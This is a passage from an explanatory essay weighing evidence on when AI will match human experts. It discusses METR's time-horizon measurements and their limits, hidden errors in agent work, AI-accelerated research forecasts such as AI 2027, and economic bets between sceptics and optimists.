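The figures in the last column are too uncertain to take literally. METR explains that measuring 99% success would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks are faulty, even a perfect agent can't score 99%. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over several years, so METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. But the table shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to rare errors. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

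At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds on half of its attempts on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Consistent failures are easier for users to plan around than random ones.

The horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for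 AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Results from software tasks also don't apply to every other kind of task. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On one set of paid programming jobs, a job's price, which should reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model could do it.

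By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

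### Errors that nobody notices

The better argument for doubting that AI will soon replace workers does not rely on any particular failure. It says that a worker's mistakes have to be rare, and that someone has to notice them in time. An average score measures neither. Suppose that an office gives the same 100 tasks to two systems:

| | Right | Wrong, with a warning | Wrong, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
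| System A | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| System B | 80 | 18 | 2 |

System A has the better score, but somebody has to check all 100 results to find its five errors, which may take nearly as long as doing the work. With System B, somebody redoes 18 tasks and two errors remain hidden. If a hidden error is serious, as it would be in a payroll or a bridge design, System B is more useful. People also make mistakes that nobody notices, so the systems should be compared with the usual staff and the usual checks.

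Landsburg made a similar point about GPT-4. It got one of his questions right when a reader told it to answer as Landsburg would. Landsburg was only mildly impressed, because a policymaker needs to know what is true, not what various economists would say. A user who doesn't know which economist is right wouldn't know which one to tell the model to imitate.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. It compares AI with people new to the work, such as freelancers, and experienced employees would often be much faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people still share METR's chart as evidence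 that models may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

Recent figures from inside AI companies support the doubters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI with projections based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario projected tasks more than 110 times as long as those observed.

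How much delay the gap implies depends on whether it is stable. If task lengths double every four months, both on benchmarks and in real work, the ratio stays at 33, and real work reaches each length about five doublings, or 20 months, later than projected. If they grow more slowly in real work, the gap widens and the benchmark is a poor guide to timing. Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October 2026. That is only four months of data from one company, but the widening is more important evidence than the gap's size.

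### The case for soon

People who expect AI to match human experts within a few years can accept nearly all of this. They point first to how fast the listed failures have disappeared. In early 2023 GPT-4 could rarely multiply two four-digit numbers, and ChatGPT got under half the questions right on a first-year physics final. By late 2025 the best models had little trouble with either kind of test. Chandra and colleagues think some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations in theoretical physics, including specialised ones.

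The selection problem affects this argument too. Researchers measured failures most carefully in arithmetic, coding and exam questions, where answers are easy to mark. Easy marking also makes training easier, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. We should therefore expect these failures to disappear faster than failures of judgement, and progress on them is a weak guide to progress on judgement.

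A second way to make progress is to add tools and checks. An employer needs a reliable system, which may include calculators, proof checkers and other models as well as the network itself. But these would not have caught the formula Claude borrowed in Schwartz's paper, and nobody has a program that recognises a good research question.

The argument that has moved forecasts most in late 2026 is that if models speed up AI research, progress measured over the past few years will understate what comes next. METR had unusual access to one company when it tried to measure this effect for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly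 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI builds a better one, less than a year away.

Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The lower end of the range, 1.3, would be a modest gain. Even a true doubling at one company might not last if the remaining work depends more on judgement or scarce computing power.

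*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, rests on this kind of feedback. AI speeds up AI research, replaces the best human researchers in 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Naam notes that, on such forecasts, AI systems in 2027 should be able to complete tasks on their own that would take people years. The AI Futures Project also treats task lengths as evidence, and Transformer quotes it calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Naam's figures for real work are therefore a direct challenge to the forecast.

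Both sides can cite the group's record. Its scenario predicted faster progress in coding scores and 80% horizons than occurred in 2025, but Mowshowitz considers the speed-up METR measured to be several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario also depends on faster research leading to superintelligence, which would have to do well even at tasks that nobody can mark automatically. METR's November tests suggest that this step is less certain than the speed-up in research.

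### People and institutions

Unlike Caplan when he was a sceptic, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is progressing fast. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in capability. They also see a gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests in METR's November update and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

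An exchange below Aaronson's post about overexcitable children illustrates the point about institutions. Aaronson had compared people who dismissed GPT-4 to farmers who dismissed the Wright brothers' aeroplane. A reader replied that enthusiasts had been wrong too, since Ford began work on a small aeroplane for everyone in 1925 and we still don't have flying cars. Aaronson answered that for a century the obstacles had been more social and economic than technical. He meant this as a defence of the technology, but it also shows that a machine can work without changing how most people live.

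Caplan now holds a view close to this. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Under the bet, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if the world economy in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At those odds, Caplan should take the bet only if he thinks Karnofsky's chance of winning is below one in six. Growth of about 7% a year for 20 years would make Caplan lose.

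The writer Freddie deBoer has offered a similar wager with a closer date. Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer bets the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, output, wages and inequality. DeBoer chose these measures because people can't easily redefine them afterwards, as they can with "human-level" AI.

These bets don't test the forecast that AI will replace the best AI researchers. That could happen in 2027 while employment figures hardly move for years, and then deBoer would win even though the forecast was right. The AI Futures Project's scenario conflicts most directly with the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan over open-ended work. If AI that automates research also closes the gap in judgement, capability could grow so fast that institutions matter less. If the gap remains, people will have to choose the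 problems and judge the results, which will limit the pace of research.

### What would change each side's view

Neither another famous proof nor another wrong 300-digit sum would be much evidence about when AI will match people. Both sides already expect rapid progress on problems that a computer can check, so another proof would not surprise them.

The AI Futures Project would have to lengthen its forecast if 2027 ended without AI that could replace the best researchers, unless a deliberate slowdown explained the delay. A repeat of METR's study could provide evidence sooner. If AI were doing more of the work at Anthropic but capabilities were no longer advancing faster than before, the feedback the forecast relies on would be weaker than the project thought. It would also count against the forecast if benchmark horizons kept rising while the companies' own figures for real work changed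 little.

Someone who doubts AI's reliability should be most persuaded if those same in-house figures catch up with the benchmarks at success rates of 80% and above. Errors would also have to become easier to notice. If an employer stopped checking an agent's routine work and found after a year that hidden mistakes had cost no more than they did with human staff, that would be better evidence than any exam result.

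Different evidence bears on each of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's two claims. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks would look temporary if METR's staff began to adopt tests that models had designed, or if an agent chose a physics question that specialists found worth pursuing. Their claim about institutions would look doubtful if large organisations handed whole jobs to a new model within months of its release, without first having to reorganise the work around it.
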